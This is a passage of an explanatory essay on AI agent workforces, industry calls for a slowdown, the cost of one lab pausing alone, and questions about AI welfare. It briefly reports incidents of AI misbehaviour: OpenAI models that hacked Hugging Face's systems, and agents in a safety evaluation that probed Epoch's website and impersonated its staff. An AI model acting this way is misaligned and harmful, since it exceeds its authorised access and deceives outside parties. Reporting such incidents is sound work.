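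Copies of an AI can also be hard to coordinate. Trammell argued in a July 2026 piece for Epoch that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if nobody knew how to divide up their work and combine the results. Thirty thousand agents may therefore have much less than thirty thousand times the value of one.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for government regulation and asking the industry to support a broader slowdown. Ghaffary describes mixed reactions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also urged a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace AI safely on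 their own. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that AI labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure their models are safe.

These positions differ most over what would happen to a company that refused to slow down. Under Amodei's proposal, a government could force it to comply. If companies pace themselves, as Altman and Huang suggested, each one decides how fast is safe, and a cautious company has no assurance that the others will be cautious too. Independent evaluators could judge whether a model was dangerous, but a company whose models passed every test could still expand as fast as it liked. So only regulation would have bound a rival like Karl, and the president of the United States, where these companies are based, had just rejected it.

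Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would be slowing down, so a binding limit on computing would reduce its sales. Huang's preference for self-regulation may still be sincere. The AI companies' interests are more mixed, because a limit on everyone would help a leading company keep its lead, while a company that was behind might welcome it less.

Anthropic acted on part of what it asked for. It repeated a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees', and it published figures on how much of its research Claude does. Both steps could help with an agreement, because rivals will hold back only if they can check that others are doing the same. Outsiders could see a new data centre much more easily than they could learn how many agents a company runs inside it.

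The same figures show why others might doubt that a slowdown is coming. Anthropic, which called for one, reported that Claude's share of leading work had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. About 6 per cent of the company's research computing in a sample week in July went to safety work. Its *When AI builds itself* had already argued in June that the world needed a plan for slowing AI development, according to The Next Web. In the following quarter, Anthropic's computing bill reached nearly $10 billion. Most of that quarter came before Amodei's September essay, so the spending does not show that he broke a promise, but it does show how fast a company can grow while asking for a way to stop.

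OpenAI paused some of its training, without waiting for an agreement, after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. This is evidence that a company in a race will sometimes accept a delay, but such a pause need not last. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were still producing new models by mid-November, when Epoch was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

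### What it costs to pause alone

Suppose that Anthropic's computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, as their spending did. If Anthropic froze its computing for three months while OpenAI carried on, OpenAI's would grow by about 32 per cent. Anthropic would then need about eleven and a half months to regain its position relative to OpenAI. If both companies froze for the three months, neither would lose anything relative to the other. A company might therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

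An agreement between the best-known companies would also leave out most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch. If these three bought fewer chips, other companies could buy the chips instead and run their own agents. The agreement might still delay the most advanced models, which is mainly what Amodei wanted. But it would do little to limit the number of digital workers, because companies could keep copying the models they already had.

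The reasons for restraint also differed from those in Ruth's case. OpenAI paused because its agents had done something it did not want. Amodei and Altman were worried about the technology's increasingly unpredictable risks. In October 2026, agents in an outside organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Events like these give a company its own reason to slow down, since it could be blamed for the damage. If all agents were perfectly obedient, that reason would mostly disappear, and companies would be less likely to hold back even if the agents were still displacing people who owned none.

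These companies are competing for revenue and more capable models, and large fleets of agents help them get both. Nobody has shown that any of these agents has welfare.

If some of the agents turned out to be minds, it would be hard to say how many there were. Epoch's two methods give OpenAI a potential workforce of 2.4 million to 80 million. Dividing the company's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 for the same machines. Someone who took the total view of welfare could therefore be wrong about the size of the population by a factor of 800, and would also need to know whether its members were happy.
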